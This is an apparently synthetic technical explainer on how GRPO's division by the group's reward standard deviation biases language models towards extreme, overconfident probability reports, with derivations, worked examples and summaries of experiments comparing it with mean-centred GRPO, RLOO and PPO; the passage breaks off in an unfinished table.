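# How group-relative advantage normalization affects hedging and expressed uncertainty in language models

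## How the training algorithms score a response, and what counts as expressed uncertainty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the model, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to improve the mathematical reasoning of a DeepSeek model. It raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO has since become a common choice for training models that reason at length before they answer.

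GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division has been shown to make models overconfident when they report the probability of an uncertain event. It is harder to establish whether either step also narrows the range of answers a model gives or trains it to stop admitting doubt, because the reward affects confidence at the same time.

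### From a sampled response to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities by repeating a loop. The model samples responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each response a number, its reward. The scorer can be a second model that has learned human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it is a program that checks the final answer and usually returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, A, and moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

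Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(response),

where π(response) is the probability the model gives to that response. The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the response more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. An advantage of zero changes nothing, and an advantage of 2 pushes twice as hard as an advantage of 1. In its usual form GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a cautious phrase in the middle of a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

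Using the raw reward as the advantage would make the updates very noisy, so algorithms usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged. For a fixed number b, the average of b × ∇ log π over the model's own responses equals b times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This argument covers only subtraction, not multiplication or division by a quantity that depends on the sampled rewards.

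Trainers often take several parameter steps on one batch of responses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping to keep those steps small. Once a token's probability has moved past a set limit (20% in the paper's best setting) in the direction set by the advantage, moving it further no longer improves the objective. GRPO keeps clipping and adds a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

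### Four ways to compute an advantage

Schulman and colleagues' Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function V, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. This prediction is the baseline, and in its simplest form the advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Shao and colleagues replaced the value function with the group's average reward for two reasons. The value function is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires extra memory and computation, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

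REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also has no value function. Its baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *Back to Basics* as a simpler replacement for PPO in training on human preferences. The remaining variant keeps GRPO's group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, so "mean-centred GRPO" is a more exact name when only the advantage is meant. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used GRPO without the standard-deviation division to train models to express their uncertainty.

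G is the number of responses in the group, rᵢ is the reward of response i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The last column follows *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which sorted the estimators by whether the average update is in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

| Algorithm | Advantage of response i | Unbiased update? |
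|---|---|---|
| PPO | rᵢ − V(text so far) | Yes, in the variant they used |
| RLOO | rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards | Yes |
| Mean-centred GRPO | rᵢ − m | Up to a constant factor |
| Standard GRPO | (rᵢ − m) / s | No |

Implementations of standard GRPO add a tiny constant to s so that they never divide by zero.

The constant factor for mean-centred GRPO arises because the group mean contains the response's own reward. Let R be the sum of all G rewards. The RLOO advantage is then

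rᵢ − (R − rᵢ)/(G − 1) = (G·rᵢ − R)/(G − 1) = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − R/G),

and R/G is just m. So the RLOO advantage is G/(G − 1) times the mean-centred one. For a group of 8 the factor is 1.14, and for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* it is 1.02. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the same identity and point out that the learning rate absorbs the constant. This is useful when reading experiments: if everything else is equal, a result for RLOO is also evidence about mean-centred GRPO.

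Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without computing an advantage.

### One group by hand

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. When each reward is 1 or 0 and k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8 ≈ 0.433.

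| Responses | Reward | Mean-centred | RLOO | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (right) | 1 | +0.750 | +0.857 | +1.732 |
| 3 to 8 (wrong) | 0 | −0.250 | −0.286 | −0.577 |

In every column the eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding, and a right answer gets three times the push of a wrong one, in the opposite direction. (Some code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. It then comes to 0.463, and the last column becomes +1.620 and −0.540.)

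Dividing by s scales every advantage within a group by the same factor, but that factor differs between groups. If four of the eight answers are right, s is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is right, s is 0.331 and the division roughly triples them, so the correct answer's advantage rises from +0.875 to +2.646. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, since prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails gain weight relative to the rest. They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but typically with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weight of prompts.

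Despite this bias, an evenly split group still produces a larger update than a lopsided one if the contrast between right and wrong responses is held fixed. Under that condition, Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the length of a prompt's whole update is proportional to s with the division and to s² without it. In a group of eight, going from four correct answers to one shrinks the update to 66% of its length under standard GRPO and to 44% under mean-centred GRPO. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal, because every advantage in it is zero. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

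None of this arithmetic refers to confidence. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer introduced by "certainly" and one introduced by "I think" both receive +1.732, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes such a reward as indifferent to the model's confidence. A trainer who wants confidence to count has to put it into the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of RLCR, a method whose reward is

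R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. GRPO then centres and divides these rewards as it would any others. It can learn only from confidence values that the model actually samples, so a model that never writes "30%" gets no direct evidence that doing so would pay.

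### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

Studies of GRPO and confidence measure different things, often under the same word.

A reported probability is a number the model writes in its answer. Bereket and Leskovec, for instance, had a model state the percentage chance, from 1 to 99, that a biological experiment would show a strong effect. The number may be the probability of an event in the world, as in this example, or the probability that the model's own answer is right.

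Models also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I may be misremembering", or abstain by declining to answer. Hedging includes both of these, as well as reporting a moderate probability. A reader can see each of them in a single response.

Sampled spread is how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same prompt many times, so it is visible only across multiple responses. Bay and Yearick treat the repeated answers in a GRPO group as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about the prompt. The standard deviation in GRPO's formula is a cruder measure because it reflects variation in the scores rather than the answers, so eight different wrong answers with the same score have a standard deviation of zero.

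Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that position is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when one token is certain and greatest when all are equally likely (Lian, 2025, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*). With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers average this over the tokens the model generates. A fast fall in the average towards zero during training is called entropy collapse.

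Confidence can also be computed from token probabilities, which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) distinguishes from verbalized confidence. The paper multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so the result depends heavily on length. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, gets a confidence of only 0.37.

These quantities can come apart completely. Take four imaginary models, each asked many times for the chance of rain tomorrow.

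| What the model does | Hedges? | Spread of answers | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes just "60%" | Yes | None | Zero |
| Writes just "99%" in six samples of ten and "1%" in the other four | No | Large | 0.67 for the choice of number |
| Always concludes "99%", after reasoning worded differently each time | No | None | High |
| Always writes just "I can't tell" | Yes, by abstaining | None | Zero |

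The first two models both forecast about 60% on average, but a user who asks once gets a sensible hedge from one and near-certainty from the other. The third would have normal token entropy while being as overconfident as the scale practically allows. So a fall in token entropy is not by itself evidence that a model has stopped hedging, and a model that hedges more does not necessarily give more varied answers.

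### Measuring whether stated confidence is any good

Hedging is good only when it is warranted. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean confidence in each bin and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 45 (75%) are right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and 24 (60%) are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A lower ECE means better calibration. Bereket and Leskovec use ten bins and compare the reported probabilities of events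 with how often the events happened.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that writes "50%" every time has an ECE of zero on a set of questions where half its answers are right. Relative calibration measures how well confidence separates correct responses from incorrect ones. It is the proportion of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, in which the correct response has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. This equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which papers abbreviate to AUC or AUROC. If two correct responses have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct response has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The model that always writes "50%" has an AUC of 0.5, which is no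 better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring all four would leave it at 0.75 but generally change the ECE. Training can therefore worsen one measure without affecting the other.

ECE and AUC describe a whole set of answers, but training needs a reward for each response. The natural choice is a proper scoring rule, which scores a reported probability so that the expected score is highest when the report equals the true probability. Two such rules recur in this literature, the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A report of 70% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.09 and a reward of −0.09. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model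 gave to what happened, which for the same report is ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36.

That the Brier score is proper takes one line of algebra. If the event has true probability p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is out of the model's hands, and the second vanishes only at q = p. The two rules differ in how hard they punish a departure from the truth. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the expected rewards are:

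| Report | Negative Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.250 | −0.765 |
| 99% | −0.294 | −1.389 |

Some plausible rewards lack this property. If the reward were the negative of the distance between report and outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time would earn −0.42 on average by honestly reporting 70% and −0.30 by reporting 100%. The reward itself would favor overconfidence, whatever algorithm used it. *LoVeC* (2025) used GRPO to train models to attach confidence scores to long-form text, and compared linear, quadratic and logarithmic rewards. All three brought confidence closer to correctness. The logarithmic reward worked best, which the paper attributes to its sharp penalty for confident errors.

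Proper scoring rules also favour the steadier of the first two rain forecasters. If the true chance of rain is 60%, the model that always writes "60%" has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The model that jumps between "1%" and "99%" has a worse expected score, 0.47, although its average forecast is the same. Training with either rule should therefore produce the steady, hedging model, provided that the updates follow the expected reward. Mean-centred GRPO meets that condition up to a constant factor, but dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks it by scaling the rewards differently depending on how the event turned out.

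## Why dividing by the group's standard deviation rewards extreme probabilities

Suppose a model has to report the chance of rain tomorrow, and the true chance is p, given everything the model can know today. In training, the model samples G responses, each ending in a report between 0 and 1. A proper scoring rule S then gives each report q a reward of S(q, 1) if it rains and S(q, 0) if it stays dry. All G rewards depend on the same outcome, and p isn't used to calculate them because nobody knows it. Bereket and Leskovec analysed GRPO in this setting to explain why their own models had become overconfident, and they traced the overconfidence to dividing by the group's standard deviation.

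### The expected advantage with and without the division

Let μ₁ be the average reward of the model's reports when it rains, and μ₀ the average when it stays dry. The true advantage of a report q is the amount by which it beats the model's typical report, averaged over the weather:

A(q) = p × [S(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) × [S(q, 0) − μ₀].

The two averages do not depend on q, so under a strictly proper rule A(q) is greatest at q = p.

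GRPO estimates this quantity from one group and one outcome. Its mean-centred advantage is (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, whose baseline is the mean of the other rewards in the group. Those rewards have an expected value of μ₁ if it rains and μ₀ if it stays dry, so the expected RLOO advantage is A(q). The expected mean-centred advantage is therefore exactly ((G − 1)/G) × A(q) for any group of two or more. With a group of four, mean-centring shrinks every expected advantage to three quarters of A(q), which doesn't change the reports' ranking.

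In *ALPHABET*, a paper on training forecasting agents, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same thing for events with any number of outcomes. They also point out that the guarantee depends on the reward. The log score of a zero probability is minus infinity, so their code raises any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 before taking the logarithm. As a result, when an outcome's true probability is below 0.001, a model scores better on average by reporting zero than by reporting the truth. This small push towards certainty comes from the reward and would remain without the division.

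Now add the division. Let σ₁ be the expected standard deviation of a group's rewards when it rains, σ₀ the same when it stays dry, and ε the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Bereket and Leskovec find that the expected advantage becomes approximately

p × [S(q, 1) − μ₁]/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) × [S(q, 0) − μ₀]/(σ₀ + ε).

The formula is the true advantage with a separate weight on each kind of weather. It is approximate because it treats G as large enough that fixing one report in the group barely changes the group's standard deviation, and because it ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation, which are computed from the same rewards.

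If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the weights would do no harm, but they differ when the reports cluster on one side of 0.5. Take reports of 0.8 and 0.9 under the negative Brier score. If it rains, they score −0.04 and −0.01, a gap of 0.03. If it stays dry, they score −0.64 and −0.81, a gap of 0.17. The larger dry-day gap should discourage the higher report, but dividing by the standard deviation greatly shrinks it relative to the rainy-day gap.

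### A group of two

In a group of two responses, the mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so each reward is half the gap away from it. The standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing by it gives the better response an advantage of exactly +1 and the worse one exactly −1, however small the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that in a group of two only the sign of the reward difference remains.

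Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6, one response reports 0.6 and the other 0.9.

| | Rain (chance 0.6) | Dry (chance 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the report 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Reward of the report 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean-centred GRPO | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.045 |
| Advantage of 0.9, standard GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The honest report has the better expected reward, and mean-centred GRPO accordingly makes 0.9 less likely on average. Standard GRPO makes it more likely. The report of 0.9 wins on six days in ten and loses on four, and the division throws away the fact that its losses are three times the size of its wins. (With G − 1 in place of G in the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.71 and the expected advantage is +0.14.)

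Raising the rival report to 0.99 lowers its expected advantage under mean-centred GRPO to −0.076, as it should for a worse forecast, but leaves it at +0.2 under standard GRPO.

Nothing here is peculiar to the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, derive from the general form of such rules that the reward for a yes-or-no event rises with the report if the event happens and falls with it if the event doesn't. The higher of two reports therefore wins exactly when the event happens, and its expected advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Neither the scoring rule nor the two reports appear in that expression. If p is above one half, 0.9 gains on 0.6 and 0.99 gains on 0.9, so the model has no reason to stop before the top of the scale. (Preference pairs made by comparing two forecasts with one outcome lose the same information.)

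### Larger groups whose reports lie close together

Groups in practice have more than two responses. Bereket and Leskovec used four per prompt in their biology experiment, and Ye and colleagues used sixteen. The advantages can then take many values, so some information about the size of the differences returns, but it is the wrong information. The following derivation from GRPO's formula applies to reports that lie close together.

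It needs one fact about proper scoring rules, which Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give as a theorem and credit to earlier work. In terms of rewards, a differentiable scoring rule is proper only if its two slopes at any report q have the form

- (1 − q) × w(q) if the event happens,
- −q × w(q) if it doesn't,

with the same non-negative weight w(q) in both. For the negative Brier score w is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The weight sets how much the rule cares about errors in each part of the scale. Honesty is optimal because of the ratio between the slopes, (1 − q) to q. At a report of 0.6 under the Brier reward, the slopes are +0.8 and −1.2. If the true chance is also 0.6, a slightly higher report gains at a rate of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and loses at a rate of 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so there is nothing to be gained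 by moving.

Let all the reports in a group lie near some value c, with mean q̄ and standard deviation s. Over so short a stretch the scoring rule is practically a straight line. If the event happens, response i has a mean-centred reward of about

(1 − c) × w(c) × (qᵢ − q̄),

and the standard deviation of the group's rewards is about (1 − c) × w(c) × s. Dividing one by the other cancels the slope and leaves (qᵢ − q̄)/s. If the event doesn't happen, the same cancellation leaves −(qᵢ − q̄)/s. Averaging over the outcome gives the expected advantages:

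- standard GRPO: (2p − 1) × (qᵢ − q̄)/s,
- mean-centred GRPO: (p − c) × w(c) × (qᵢ − q̄).

The mean-centred expression changes sign at c = p, so reports below the true probability rise, reports above it fall, and both settle at p. The standard expression does not contain c. Its sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so it pushes reports in the same direction whatever their current value. Reports end up at the top of the scale when the true probability is 51% and at the bottom when it is 49%, though the push is weak when p is close to one half and zero when p is exactly one half.

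A group of four shows the size of the effect. The true chance is again 0.6, and the reward is the negative Brier score, this time without the straight-line approximation.

| Report | Expected advantage, mean-centred GRPO | Expected advantage, standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.0004 | −0.288 |
| 0.59 | +0.0004 | −0.070 |
| 0.61 | +0.0004 | +0.109 |
| 0.63 | −0.0004 | +0.249 |

Mean-centred GRPO favours the two reports nearest the truth only slightly, because a proper score is nearly flat around its best value. Standard GRPO favours higher reports, with advantages hundreds of times larger. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains confidence with a Brier reward, leaves out the division for a related reason: it can amplify small differences in a continuous reward into extreme updates.

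The negative of the distance between report and outcome is an improper reward that favours overconfidence on its own. Its expected value for a report q is −p + (2p − 1) × q, a straight line in q that also has slope 2p − 1. When the reports are close together, standard GRPO turns every smooth proper score into this reward.

When the confidences in a group are tightly clustered, standard GRPO cancels the scoring rule's weight w(c), so the choice of rule matters much less. Mean-centred GRPO keeps the weight in the update, so rules that share an optimum can still train different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper rules on questions about news events, without dividing by the standard deviation. The expected calibration error of the trained models ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule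 that concentrates its weight near one half. The main comparison had only one training run per rule, so the ranking is uncertain.

Bereket and Leskovec worked mainly with the log score and saw the same pattern of bias in simulations with the Brier score. They hypothesized that strictly proper rules in general would behave the same way because they are strictly concave. Some of these rules are not concave, such as the one with its weight near one half, which is convex for low reports. But concavity doesn't matter when reports are close together, because the cancellation in the derivation requires only that the slopes exist and are not zero.

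The constant ε weakens the effect when it is at least comparable to the standard deviation of the rewards, because the denominator is then nearly the same for both outcomes and division leaves the ratio between the slopes almost unchanged. Ye and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ when they tested the division. Suppose fifteen of sixteen reports are 0.60, one is 0.61, and the event happens. The Brier rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.0019, almost two thousand times that constant. With reports in whole percentages, ε therefore has practically no effect near the middle of the scale, except when all reports agree and every advantage is zero. Making ε much larger than the standard deviation would restore honest incentives, but only by turning standard GRPO into mean-centred GRPO with a rescaled learning rate.

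### A target that moves with the model

Ye and colleagues describe the distortion in a form that covers any number of outcomes. Let an event have K mutually exclusive outcomes with true chances p₁, …, p_K. A report is now a whole distribution over the outcomes. Let σₖ be the standard deviation, across the model's reports, of the score they would get if outcome k occurred. Their Proposition 2 states that, as the group grows without limit, the expected update under standard GRPO points in the same direction as an honest proper-score update for an event whose chances are

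p̃ₖ = [pₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [pⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)].

The effective target is each outcome's true chance divided by σₖ, the standard deviation of scores under that outcome, with the results rescaled to sum to 1. Training pulls the model towards this target instead of the true chances, and the two match only when all the σₖ are equal.

The proof first fixes the outcome k. For a very large group, the mean then converges to its expected value and the standard deviation converges to σₖ. The mean drops out because the gradient ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own responses, leaving the ordinary update divided by σₖ + ε. Averaging over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, gives the formula. The earlier two-outcome analysis ignored the dependence between the group's mean and standard deviation, but this proof doesn't have to because both converge to constants.

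When there are two outcomes and the model's reports are closely spaced around c, the slopes from the previous derivation make σ₁ proportional to 1 − c and σ₀ proportional to c. If ε is negligible, the odds of the effective target equal the true odds times the odds of the model's current reports. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a true chance of 0.6 gives true odds of 1.5.

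| Where the reports cluster | Effective target |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 |

A model whose reports start too low moves in the right direction, although its target is also too low at first. When its reports reach 0.5, the target equals the true value of 0.6. When the reports reach 0.6, the target has risen to 0.69, and it stays above the reports as they keep rising. Training would therefore also push a model that already reported 0.6 above the true value.

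Bereket and Leskovec describe the same runaway as a positive feedback loop and demonstrate it by simulation. They set the true probability at 0.7, used groups of 1,000 reports, and compared three hypothetical models. One spread its reports evenly over the scale, one concentrated them around 0.7, and one put nearly all of them close to 1. Standard GRPO estimated the advantages accurately for the evenly spread model. It overestimated the advantage of overconfident reports for the model centred on 0.7, and overestimated it more for the overconfident model. Inserting these three distributions and the Brier reward into the formula for p̃ gives targets of about 0.70, 0.79 and 0.98.

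The proposition has three limits, which the paper acknowledges. It describes the pull at one moment. The σₖ change as the model changes, so the proposition does not identify a single objective that training maximizes throughout. It also leaves out clipping and penalties for badly formatted answers. Finally, it assumes that every response in the group rests on the same evidence, but agents that search for their own evidence may find different articles and so have different correct forecasts.

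### Sharper, flatter or shifted

For a yes-or-no event, a forecast that matches the true probability can only become more extreme. For events with more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues prove that the effective target is at least as sharp as the true distribution if more likely outcomes have smaller σₖ. Without that ordering, the target may be flatter than the true distribution or shift probability from one outcome to another.

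An election with candidates A, B and C shows how each case can arise. In this example, the reports cluster tightly around the true chances, the reward is the negative Brier score summed over the candidates, and ε is negligible. Which case arises then depends on how the sampled reports differ from one another.

| True chances of A, B, C | How the reports differ | Ratio of σ for A, B, C | Effective target |
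|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 15%, 15% | More or less on A, the rest shared equally | 3 : 7 : 7 | 84%, 8%, 8% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | More or less on A, the rest shared equally | 3 : 2 : 2 | 31%, 35%, 35% |
| 45%, 35%, 20% | More or less on A at B's expense, C fixed | 9 : 11 : 1 | 18%, 11%, 71% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training depend on how often a report scores better than the others in its group, not by how much. When outcome A has a 70% chance, a report that gives A a higher probability than the others do wins seven times in ten, so training sharpens the forecast. When A is the most likely outcome but has only a 40% chance, such a report loses six times in ten. Training then lowers A's probability, and the forecast becomes flatter than it should be.

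In the election where A has a 45% chance, all the reports earn almost the same reward if C wins, because they agree about C. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small remaining differences until they weigh as much as the large differences under A or B, so C gets 71% of the target despite having only a 20% chance of winning. The model cannot move towards that target immediately, because none of its reports differ on C. Training first moves probability from A to B, the less likely of the two, because extra probability on A raises the reward only in the 45% of cases where A wins.

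The theory therefore predicts that forecasts will generally be distorted, but overconfident only under further conditions. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, which included events with several outcomes, the distortion was excessive sharpening.

### Why larger groups do not cure it

The problem comes from dividing by σ₁ when the event happens and by σ₀ when it doesn't, so a larger group doesn't remove it. A larger group only brings the group's standard deviation closer to whichever of the two applies. Even if the model makes a thousand reports on tomorrow's weather, they are all scored against the same outcome. Their standard deviation measures how much the differences among the reports make the rewards vary under that outcome, and contains no information about how the rewards would have varied under the other.

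Training on many similar events doesn't help either. Rainy and dry days average out over a long run of training, but GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation before that averaging happens, so the losses on dry days are already the wrong size.

Ye and colleagues show how much information the division destroys. Suppose a trainer doubles the reward whenever it rains and leaves it unchanged on dry days. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, the model's best report is now 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75 instead of 0.6. But on a rainy day the doubling also doubles the group's standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same apart from the effect of ε. Standard GRPO therefore trains the model identically under both rewards, at every group size, even though their best reports differ.

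Group size matters while the model's reports are still widely spread. When the reports cover the whole scale evenly, the higher report in a group of two has an expected advantage of 2p − 1, whereas the simulated groups of 1,000 showed no bias. Large groups can therefore lead a model towards the truth early in training, but once its reports gather there, the division starts to push them towards the extremes. The distortion also need not change steadily with group size. For a different kind of reward, a bonus for varied answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that the distortion from the division rises and falls as the group grows.

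A denominator that doesn't depend on the outcome being scored would help. A single standard deviation for a whole batch of prompts comes close, since one event hardly changes it. Another option is to reward the model for matching a known probability instead of a single outcome. The reward is then no longer random, so dividing by the group's standard deviation only rescales it. Bereket and Leskovec consider training on such probabilities but note that somebody must have reliable estimates beforehand. The simplest option is to omit the division, as Turtel and colleagues did to keep the scoring rule on its original scale across groups.

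## Experiments on reported probabilities, with and without the division

An easy way to test the theory is to train two copies of a model on the same uncertain events with the same proper scoring rule, one with the division and one without. The probabilities reported by the first copy should move towards 0% and 100%, while those from the second should settle near the true chances. Three teams have made this comparison, and all three got more extreme forecasts with the division. The damage to forecast quality ranged from slight to severe.

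### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec began with a problem in which they knew every true probability. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew the answers accordingly. Their model was essentially a table that held, for each category, adjustable probabilities for 99 tokens representing reports of 1% to 99%. It answered each question by sampling one token, and the reward was the log score. Because the model had no earlier training and did no reasoning, any overconfidence had to come from the algorithm.

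Training with standard GRPO led to reported probabilities of 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below it. With mean-centred GRPO, RLOO and PPO, the reported probabilities ended close to the true rates.

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real laboratory data. Perturb-seq experiments use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb one gene at a time, then measure the activity of each gene in individual cells. Bereket and Leskovec turned a large dataset of this kind into yes-or-no questions about whether disturbing a particular gene strongly affects a particular feature of the cell. The correct answer was yes for half the questions. The model reasoned in text and gave a percentage, again with the log score as its reward and four responses per question. The test questions were about genes whose disturbance the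 model had not seen in training.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | ECE, genes | AUC, simulated | AUC, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

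Accuracy here is the share of events where the outcome was the one the model rated more likely, so reports of 51% and 99% count the same. The AUC here compares events that happened with events that didn't, rather than right answers with wrong ones.

The simulated figures for standard GRPO are almost exactly what we would expect from a model that reports only extreme probabilities. When rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the likelier answer in a category is correct 75% of the time on average. A model that assigns it 99% is therefore off by 0.24, and the measured ECE was 0.239. Accuracy doesn't suffer because the model still separates likely events from unlikely ones. But it gives a 55% category and a 95% category the same probability, and those ties lower its AUC to 0.75, compared with about 0.83 for a perfect forecaster.

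In the gene experiment the collapse was nearly as complete. At an accuracy of 67%, the ECE would be 0.32 if every report were 1% or 99%, and standard GRPO's ECE was 0.292. Such a model is of limited use to a biologist who wants to pick the twenty most promising experiments from a long list, because it gives far too many candidates nearly the same score.

The three well-calibrated algorithms use different baselines but give nearly the same results, so subtracting the group mean did not harm calibration in either experiment.

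Clipping could also have caused the miscalibration, since it too biases the update. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec compared one parameter update per batch, where clipping has no effect, with ten updates per batch, where it does. They also tightened the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.001. The results were nearly identical across all these settings. In the gene experiment, all four algorithms used clipping with eight updates per batch, and three of them still produced calibrated probabilities.

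### Prediction-market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, extended the comparison to news events. They took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model only news from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

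The mean-centred GRPO run differed from the standard run only in leaving out the division. Both used groups of four and went through the questions once, in chronological order. The team also trained the model with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and does not divide, and with DPO. These two runs are looser comparisons because ReMax had twice the learning rate and DPO went over its data four times. The team avoided repeat passes in the other runs because they led to severe overfitting.

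With the division, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. One response from the standard model concludes that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", which shows that a model can hedge in words and report a probability that expresses certainty in the same sentence.

A forecast of 95% is not wrong in itself, though, and these shares measure how bold the forecasts were rather than how good. The published version of the paper tests on 1,265 questions and shows the scores of the different runs only in a chart. An earlier version, which tested on about 3,300 questions, gives them as numbers:

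| Training | Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
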